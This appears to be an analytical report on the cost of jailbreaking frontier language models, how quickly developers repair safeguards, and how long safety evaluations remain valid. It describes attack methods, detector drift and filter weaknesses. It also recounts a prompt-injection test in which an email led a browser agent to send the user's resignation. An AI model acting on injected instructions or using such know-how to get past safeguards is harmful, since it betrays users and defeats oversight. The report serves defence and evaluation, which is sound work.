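According to the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 or any of the other three models in the table. The report therefore doesn't support FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the $58 attack as working across every domain.

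The average simply divides what the researchers spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But a real attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first universal one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

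In an invented example, each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker tries every attack on eight requests and drops any that works on fewer than four. The rest are tried on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If one attack in ten gets the full test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack. If one attack in 50 is universal, finding one costs an average of $0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. In the real calculation, the cost is also higher when the successful attacks are nearly identical, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

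The estimated price of breaking a model depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average was $24, the second estimate was $206, and the estimate for an attacker who gives every attack the full test was $954. The ranking is much more reliable than any of these prices because the order of the models stayed the same. Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini was next, and Claude and GPT were the most resistant.

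The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, not an estimate of what a jailbreak would cost. If 0.3% of the possible attacks were universal, 1,000 random attacks would all fail with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 1,000 fail, we can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%, and an attacker choosing at random would need more than 330 attacks on average to find a universal one. Because the limit depends on the size of the test, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to random search among these components, and an attacker with a better method might spend much less.

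### Why passing is only a minimum

FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because a model can pass and still be easy for a better attacker to break. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they are too expensive to run on this scale. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so passing this test is weak evidence of how a model would fare against them.

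The table shows the effect of expertise. About 6% of the random attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the experienced tester put together, so someone with that tester's knowledge would probably have needed only one or two tries to find one. The tester hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, and could probably have done even better by doing so.

Errors in judging the replies may also have hidden some jailbreaks. People checked 600 replies and found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The biology figure comes from only 60 replies, and ten expert-guided attacks did pass the biology test on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the judge may have missed universal biology jailbreaks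 on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the tests found none.

This problem is less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT. The human check included 200 replies from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review it found no successful jailbreaks among them.

In other ways, the prices are too low. They cover only the cost of using the models, so an attacker without FAR.AI's software would also have to build something similar. They leave out the cost of banned accounts, although the researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts. Timm and colleagues also checked only that the harmful answers were specific and relevant, while AISI's definition of a universal jailbreak requires them to be accurate.

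The leaderboard also shows that a new version can improve in one domain but not in others. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

### Jailbreaks the leaderboard missed

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for two models that passed FAR.AI's test. None of the leaderboard's 1,500 attacks was universal on GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). It took them six hours (*GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*).

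AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the problems found in each. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results are compatible with the leaderboard. FAR.AI tested the public versions, which may have included fixes for the flaws AISI had found. AISI's experts could also adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI used a fixed set.

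In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI also had help that no ordinary attacker would get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback on how its filters classified each attempt. This access mainly makes a jailbreak easier to find, so an outsider would probably need longer. But once someone has found one, other people may be able to use it without the same access.

The 7 hours from 2025 came from a test on biology, and the 6 hours for GPT-5.5 came from one on cyberattacks, where many harmful requests resemble legitimate security work. The similar times therefore don't show that safeguards have stopped improving.

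OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, the computing would cost more than $700,000, over 50 times the leaderboard's $14,000 limit. The search found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them, though that last result applies only to this jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the computing went into finding that jailbreak, so an attacker might need far less computing.

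OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban an account that keeps seeking dangerous help. None of the published figures measures how often a ban would stop attackers before they found their first universal jailbreak. To measure this, testers would have to use ordinary accounts without the company's enforcement team knowing about the test, and count the accounts they lost.

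Testers also need enough time. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. A few days may be enough to find a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours. But if safeguards improved another 40-fold, the search would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person, and a short test might miss a universal jailbreak.

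### Newer models

Some recent models are still easy to break. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In November 2026, it gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% when the researchers used one reusable attack, which worked in every domain they tested. FAR.AI had found the same contrast in May, when Struppek and colleagues used an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

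If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another, so the capable model that takes the least time and money to break matters more than the average. But that model may be less useful to the attacker. NIST reports that an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3, would help develop cyberattacks despite its safeguards. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore allow time for other protections, even if weaker models remain easy to break.

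For the newest closed models, the available figures are mostly success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, this was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates don't show whether any one attack works on most requests, or how long an expert would take to find one that does.

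### Public claims of jailbreaks

Soon after a major release, people often claim online to have jailbroken the new model, which is plausible because AISI's experts have often needed only hours. Some also claim to have a single attack that works on every leading model, which would be more surprising. On the leaderboard, hundreds of attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack outside FAR.AI's collection might still work on all four.

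A screenshot is poor evidence for either claim. It shows one reply, which might be the only success in a hundred attempts. The reply might be wrong, or the model might have given it without a jailbreak.

An independent tester could confirm a claimed universal jailbreak. The person claiming it would share the attack privately, and the tester would choose the harmful requests. The tester would run the attack on the public product with all its filters in place, record the version and date, and report every attempt, including failures. The tester would also try the same requests without the attack, and have experts check whether the harmful answers were accurate. For a claim about every leading model, the tester would need to use the same text on each. If the attacker had to rewrite it for each model, the claim would be about an adaptable technique, and the hours spent adapting it should count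 towards the cost.

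## How quickly can defenders respond to a new attack?

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only until the developer blocks it. The developer first has to learn about the attack from its own tests, users' conversations or an outside report. It then usually generates variants of the attack, because a filter trained on a single prompt may recognise little else. Finally, it retrains the filter or the model and checks that the change doesn't make the system refuse too many harmless requests.

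Developers can usually change a filter sooner than they can change a model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every attack in advance. The researchers tested this with six attack strategies against three models, each protected by an input filter.

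In the hardest version of the test, the defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised each strategy and made 1,000 attempts to write variants that applied it to other harmful requests. The best of five ways to use these variants was to fine-tune the filter on them, along with harmless requests. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies, which the defender had not seen. The altered version of a strategy that puts the request into code, for example, used a different code.

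Much of the benefit came from the variants. The average attack success rate was 12% when Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. The type of repair also mattered, as filters that searched for patterns of text worked well against the same kind of attack but much less well against altered versions.

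The best method hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. This may be partly an artefact of the test, because the fine-tuning data and the test requests came from the same collection of conversations, which the original filter had probably not been trained on.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the updated filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after it happened. That is a serious limitation when one harmful answer could do great damage, and they say that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

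Later systems automate more of the work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects jailbreaks from papers and online communities to update its filter, which detected 93.1% of attacks from ten strategies before they reached the model. *DARWIN* (2026) keeps retraining a filter on the output of an evolving attacker, and reports that the filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. These detection rates don't show how soon either system could block an attack that was new to it.

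### Where the hours go

Sangfor, a security company in China, uses a similar system in its own filter product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for Sangfor, gives approximate times for each step.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
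| A program checks the examples and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
| The filter is retrained on eight Nvidia H100 chips | 6 hours |
| Extra training, if the first attempt falls short | 8 hours |

A repair took 16 to 24 hours with the system, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff labelled the examples and corrected the filter by hand. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language its models wrote poorly, and staff took over.

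Training is the longest single step in most repairs, but the table doesn't include the time before anyone notices the attack or the final review before release. Ming and colleagues say these now determine how quickly defenders can respond. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 would shorten the jailbreak's useful life only from about 25 days to 22.

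Automatic discovery can miss threats. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when it detects unusual inputs. When Ming's group tested the filter on two new kinds of misinformation, it never updated itself because the requests looked ordinary.

Sangfor's system also trains its filter on harmless requests written in the same style as the attack, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself. The original filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Retraining reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked to 1.7% and barely changed the share of harmful prompts caught, which was 97.7%.

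### A detector that falls behind

Piet and colleagues studied what happens to a detector when nobody updates it. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the attacks were simulated. To simulate them, the team took 76 jailbreaks from a public website and sampled ten prompts a day, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing support. The data therefore reflect how the popularity of public jailbreaks changed over time, not what attackers sent to any particular company.

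Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it missed 4.2%, while a detector retrained every week missed 0.3%. To compare the detectors fairly, they set each one to block 0.1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 1,000 of them.

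The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones. But when the first detector had only one week of labelled data and retrained itself monthly, it did hardly better than one that was never retrained.

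The self-trained detector did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. It caught only 12% of prompts with GCG suffixes and 9% of those from another automated attack, neither of which appeared in its training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that tests a prompt's effects. If a prompt gets a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others and checks whether those also get harmful replies. This monitor caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of those from the other attack.

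The second monitor was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, and it can react only after an attack has worked. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new kinds of attack for staff, who could then add them to the detector's training data. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker trying to evade it could make it fail much sooner than this gradual drift suggests.

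### Finding the attack first

A developer can gain time by finding attacks before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections against the agent. This model can test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. This gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see that reasoning.

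In one test, OpenAI's attacker wrote an email that caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains the agent to resist them and looks for ways to improve its other safeguards. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a model retrained in this way. OpenAI says that its attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had not. But it doesn't report how long repairs took or how often attacks succeeded before and after them, so readers can't tell how much each round helps. OpenAI later used GPT-Red, an attacker that extends the same approach, to test models before release.

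Companies also need reports from outsiders, and some offer bug bounties, payments for privately reporting a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from approved participants who signed a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

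The confidentiality agreements could slow repairs at other companies. If a jailbreak transfers to another company's model, it is unclear whether the person who found it may warn that company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows such warnings and is open to anyone, but it doesn't pay participants.

Reporting a jailbreak helps only if someone acts on the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says companies currently decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to collect reports, pass them to every affected company and publish how long fixes take.

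### Repairing one attack or removing a class

Blocking a reported jailbreak doesn't necessarily remove the weakness behind it, and retraining a filter on some attacks can do little to stop others. Ming and colleagues scored each version of Sangfor's filter from 0 to 100, deducting points for missed attacks and for blocked harmless requests. Five rounds of retraining on other threats, including two other kinds of disguise, raised its score on requests disguised with mathematical symbols from 58 to only 69. A sixth round, aimed at that disguise, raised it to 97.

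The sixth repair did generalise beyond its training examples. The filter scored 92 on prompts reproduced from a published attack of the same kind, up from 77 before the repair. This is good evidence that a repair can protect against much of a class of attacks, although the published attack had not been adapted to the new filter.

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 targeted one technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it restricted foreigners' access three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

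The 19-day suspension included talks with the government, so it doesn't show how long the technical work took. The urgency of the repair was also in dispute. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

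The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, and reducing such errors can take longer than blocking an attack. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts, retraining and testing. As a result, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A developer can therefore block a whole subject at once, but legitimate users may wait weeks for a more precise filter.

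Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Even after a developer blocks individual jailbreaks, others of the same kind may remain, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. To show that it had blocked the whole class, the developer would have to let skilled attackers adapt to the repaired system and find that they still fail.

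### Hosted models and released weights

Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5 because people used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. On a hosted service, the operator can add a filter, replace the model or ban an account, and users can't keep the old version. The operator can also search any stored conversations for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak, although it can't take back answers the model already gave.

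A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. Anyone who downloads them can run a complete copy without contacting the developer. Deleting the official download doesn't delete those copies, and an attacker can ignore a safer version and keep using the old one. DeepSeek and other companies that host DeepSeek-V4-Pro could block the jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used on it, but only in their own services.

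## How long does a defence evaluation stay valid after deployment?

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. That will always be true of those attacks and that version of the model, but for someone choosing a model in December, it is a good guide to how well the safeguards work only if nothing important has changed since July.

### What a test result asserts

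A complete evaluation result specifies the system tested, the attackers, their budget and the date. The system includes the model version, its filters and any account bans. The description of the attackers should cover their skills, their tools and what they knew about the safeguards, and their budget can be measured in attempts, hours or money. A bare statement that a model "resists jailbreaks" omits all this, so nobody can tell when it has stopped being true.

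An evaluation result can go out of date when the developer changes the system. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology filter with a more precise one, so tests of the first filter don't measure the second, which may be better or worse at stopping real misuse. Franco's tests suggest that persuasion worked better on the next version, Fable 5.1, than on Fable 5.

A new attack can also make an unchanged system easier to break for the person who found it, or for everyone if they publish it. FAR.AI, for example, broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes with a jailbreak from social media.

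Attackers can also improve without anyone publishing a particular jailbreak. When Kurakin and colleagues used a newer attacking model, they broke an unchanged Gemini 3.7 Flash far more often.

Finally, a company can put a model to new uses or give new people access to it. Tests of a chatbot reveal little about prompt injection once the model can read a user's email. OpenAI offers vetted experts stronger capabilities than the public gets through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Tests of the public product don't show what someone could do with a stolen expert account.

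### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to jailbreak a model and all fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

An attack success rate below 1% may still be too high. At 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

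Real models can have rates this low and still fail many times. In November 2026, Gray Swan held a 12-day public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About a quarter of the contestants broke a model at least once, and 2.8% of all messages succeeded. Against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% of messages succeeded, which would be roughly 650 successes if contestants spread their messages evenly across the models. The table shows that a model with a true rate of 0.3% could easily pass a smaller test.

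| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. If the 300 attempts are ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and the rewordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only 30 attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

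The limit also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the testers sampled from a collection of known jailbreaks, an attack from outside that collection could still work every time. Yin's trained attacker, for example, broke models on which a standard handwritten injection had always failed. Making 3,000 attempts with the handwritten injection would have given a tighter limit on its own success rate, but not on the trained attacker's.

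The same problem arises over time. Next month's attackers will use techniques that nobody had at the time of the test, and the test cannot sample those techniques however many attempts it includes.

### How quickly could the price fall?

FAR.AI estimated that breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost more than about $14,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. We can work out how long it would take for the higher price to fall to the lower one if it halved at regular intervals. If the starting cost is C₀ and the halving time is *h*, the cost after time *t* is

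C(*t*) = C₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

so the time to reach a lower cost C is

*t* = *h* × log₂(C₀ / C)

The price has to halve about 5.5 times (log₂ 46.7) to fall from $14,000 to $300. The halving times in the table are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the answer depends on them. The last column starts from $140,000 because $14,000 is a lower limit.

| Assumed halving time | From $14,000 to $300 | From $140,000 to $300 |
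|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 17 months | 27 months |
| 12 months | 5.5 years | 9 years |

A starting price ten times as high adds only 3.3 halvings. A developer that wants its safeguards to last therefore gains more from slowing the price's fall than from raising the price on release day, unless it can raise it by a factor of hundreds. For the same reason, two rough measurements of the price taken six months apart are more useful than one precise measurement today.

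Nobody appears to have published a measured halving time for the effort needed to break an unchanged system. The nearest figure comes from Piet and colleagues, whose detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Someone trying jailbreaks at random would have needed about 500 attempts to get one past the detector at the start and about 18 at the end. If that number fell by a constant percentage each month, it halved roughly every two months. But this estimate comes from one detector tested mostly on simulated attacks from 2023, and the initial miss rate was so low that a small error in it would change the estimate a lot.

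AISI's times for breaking two systems released six months apart suggest that developers can improve safeguards quickly between releases. These times don't show how the effort needed to break either system changed after its release.

The price may fall suddenly rather than smoothly. It could stay at $14,000 for a year, drop to almost nothing on the day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, then rise again when the developer blocks that jailbreak. A halving time would then describe any one model poorly, though it might still describe the average over many models.

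### Expiry dates, triggers and continual testing

The simplest rule is to give each evaluation an expiry date. A customer or regulator can check the date without knowing anything about recent attacks, and the developer doesn't have to notice a problem before it tests again. But the right date is hard to choose. Suppose a system costs $14,000 to break when it is evaluated, and the evaluation expires after six months. If the price of breaking it halved every three months, it would cost $3,500 to break by the expiry date. If the price halved every month, it would cost about $220, and the system would have been cheap to break for some time before the retest. Where little has changed, a fixed date makes safety staff repeat tests when they could be working on a newer model.

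Triggers concentrate retesting on times when something has changed. A developer might retest whenever it updates the model or a filter, when someone publishes a new class of attack, or, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend, when more capable attacking models become available. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre propose a "dual-trigger" approach to assessing risk, which uses both safety benchmark results and measures of a model's capabilities.

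But a trigger for retesting works only if someone notices it and agrees that it counts. If an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, nothing prompts a new test. Ten small filter updates might each seem too minor to justify one, even if together they change the system a great deal. The decision about whether a change is important enough is usually made by the company that would have to pay for the test and might have to withdraw a product because of it.

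Continual testing shortens the delay. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on new releases, dates each model's report and keeps a public log of changes to the results. It keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its repeated contests bring in attacks that its own researchers might not think of, so they can reveal kinds of weakness that nobody predicted.

Continual testing costs more, though, and its results are harder to interpret. If a model's break rate rises from one contest to the next, the model may have become weaker, or the contestants may have improved. Testers can separate the two by replaying some old attacks alongside the new ones. They also need to run new attacks on old models, because testing each model only at release will miss the decline that Kurakin and colleagues found in Gemini 3.7 Flash. Contests can also miss attacks that their inventors would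 rather sell or use than reveal for a prize.

These approaches work better together. Continual testing can show when a trigger has occurred, and a set date ensures that someone looks again even if nobody has noticed anything. However, the developer can't repair downloaded copies of an open model, so for those copies a retest can only serve as a warning.

### What the EU rules require

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on repeat evaluation. Its AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfil these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Enforcement of the Act's duties was due to begin on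 2 August 2026.

A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time the model is released. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

After release, the Code requires the company to update its report in response to certain events and also by a set date. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change to the model or its uses, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations or greatly improve evaluation methods. A new class of jailbreak or a much better attack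 program could count as such a development, although the Code doesn't name either. If the update is due to a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

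None of these exceptions depends on what attackers can do. A company can therefore skip the six-month update for an unchanged model even if attackers have become much stronger, unless it notices this and applies one of the triggers. The six-month rule also covers only a company's most capable models. Older models may stay on sale for years, and their defences are the most likely to become outdated, because attackers keep improving after developers have turned to newer models. Even when an update is due, the company doesn't have to repeat any part of its earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", so it could reuse an old jailbreak test it judged still sound.

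Other parts of the Code reduce this problem. Companies must run lighter evaluations at suitable points during a model's life, which they may set by time or other criteria. After release, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. This access could matter more than testing before release, which is often brief. The longest continuous access that one developer gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

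The Code will also need revision. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, its drafters asked the European Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. The changes in attackers described above happen much faster than that, so until then much depends on how the AI Office interprets words such as "materially".

### What developers promise

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). A framework usually sets out which dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what safeguards it needs when it finds them.

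OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the EU Code. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It lists nearly the same three exceptions as the Code, but the first is slightly broader, because OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially" changed and doesn't mention the model's tendencies or tools. OpenAI also has a good deal of freedom over when to test, because it writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

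The same framework treats a single measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower limit, since better tools and methods may later bring out more. By the same reasoning, the best jailbreak that testers find by release day is a lower limit on what attackers will eventually achieve.

OpenAI described its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before release, OpenAI attacks its most advanced models with automated programs, and outside testers examine the most capable ones. After release, AI agents and staff look for accounts that are misusing the model.

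Neither EconoTimes nor 日本時事新聞 mentions a timetable for repeating the jailbreak tests on a model that is already public. By contrast, OpenAI continually tests the barriers that keep research models off the internet by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. It may also keep attacking its released products, as it did with the agent in its Atlas browser. A public commitment to do so would let outsiders check whether it does.

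Giving outside assessors long-term access could also help, because they could notice a gradual weakening of safeguards that a two-week test would miss. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine its models' safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

Safety frameworks go out of date, as test results do. In August 2026, OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. OpenAI had already revised the framework by then. The revised *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Safeguards that meet this requirement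 at release could fall short months later, so a developer that takes it seriously has to reassess them after release.

### Writing expiry into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in those industries, because new and complicated behaviour emerges with each increase in capability. The paper is about training, but companies could use the same kind of argument for safeguards against jailbreaks.

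In an invented example, a developer argues that a novice can't get sustained help with a biological weapon from its model for less than $10,000. The evidence is that six experts each spent 40 hours on the released system without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the company banned most of the test accounts within a day. The argument assumes that nobody has published a working universal jailbreak, that the filters are still the ones the experts tested, and that no freely available attacking model does much better than those the experts used. The developer lists each assumption, names a person to check it, and states how soon it will retest or restrict access if one fails.

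Such a document would be more useful than a success rate because readers could see which developments should change their minds. AISI's counts of expert hours suit it well because the developer can repeat the measurement and compare the two figures. But even with more testing, a safety case can list only the conditions the developer has thought of, and the attack that breaks the system may depend on one that isn't listed.

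### How a published score ages

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when a request uses common attack techniques. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests but also rewards answering harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

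The launch article permanently records the results from launch day, while a separate leaderboard shows the latest ones. Anyone who quotes the article in mid-2027 will be quoting six-month-old results.

Scores on the public tests may lose value over time because developers could train models on the questions, on purpose or by accident. One of these tests is adapted from *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of national-security and public-safety risks that had been public for well over a year when the index appeared. The experiments in *SoK* suggest that such training also helps with new requests, so the scores wouldn't necessarily become meaningless, but a high score could still exaggerate a model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

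Old tests can also become too easy. XSTest is a public test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. OR-Bench, another public test in the index, also measures needless refusals and could become saturated too. When most models score near the maximum, a stable score may hide improvement or decline.

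The fifth test uses a fixed set of common techniques, so it measures resistance to what attackers were already doing in 2026. Artificial Analysis plans to include more sophisticated techniques in later versions. That should make the index more relevant, but an unchanged model's score could then fall.

Combining test results into one score can also hide a failure. In a simple average of five tests, a model whose attack test score dropped from 90 to 50 would lose only 8 points overall. The real index uses a different formula, but anyone worried about jailbreaks should still check the attack result separately.

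Scores for open and closed models will become outdated in different ways. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so a score can be out of date as soon as a developer adds a new filter. It runs open models on its own machines without filters. This may understate how well a company's hosted version is protected, but it matches what an attacker with the downloaded weights would face. Those weights never change, so that copy's true resistance can only fall as attackers improve.

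### Could layered safeguards stay expensive to break?

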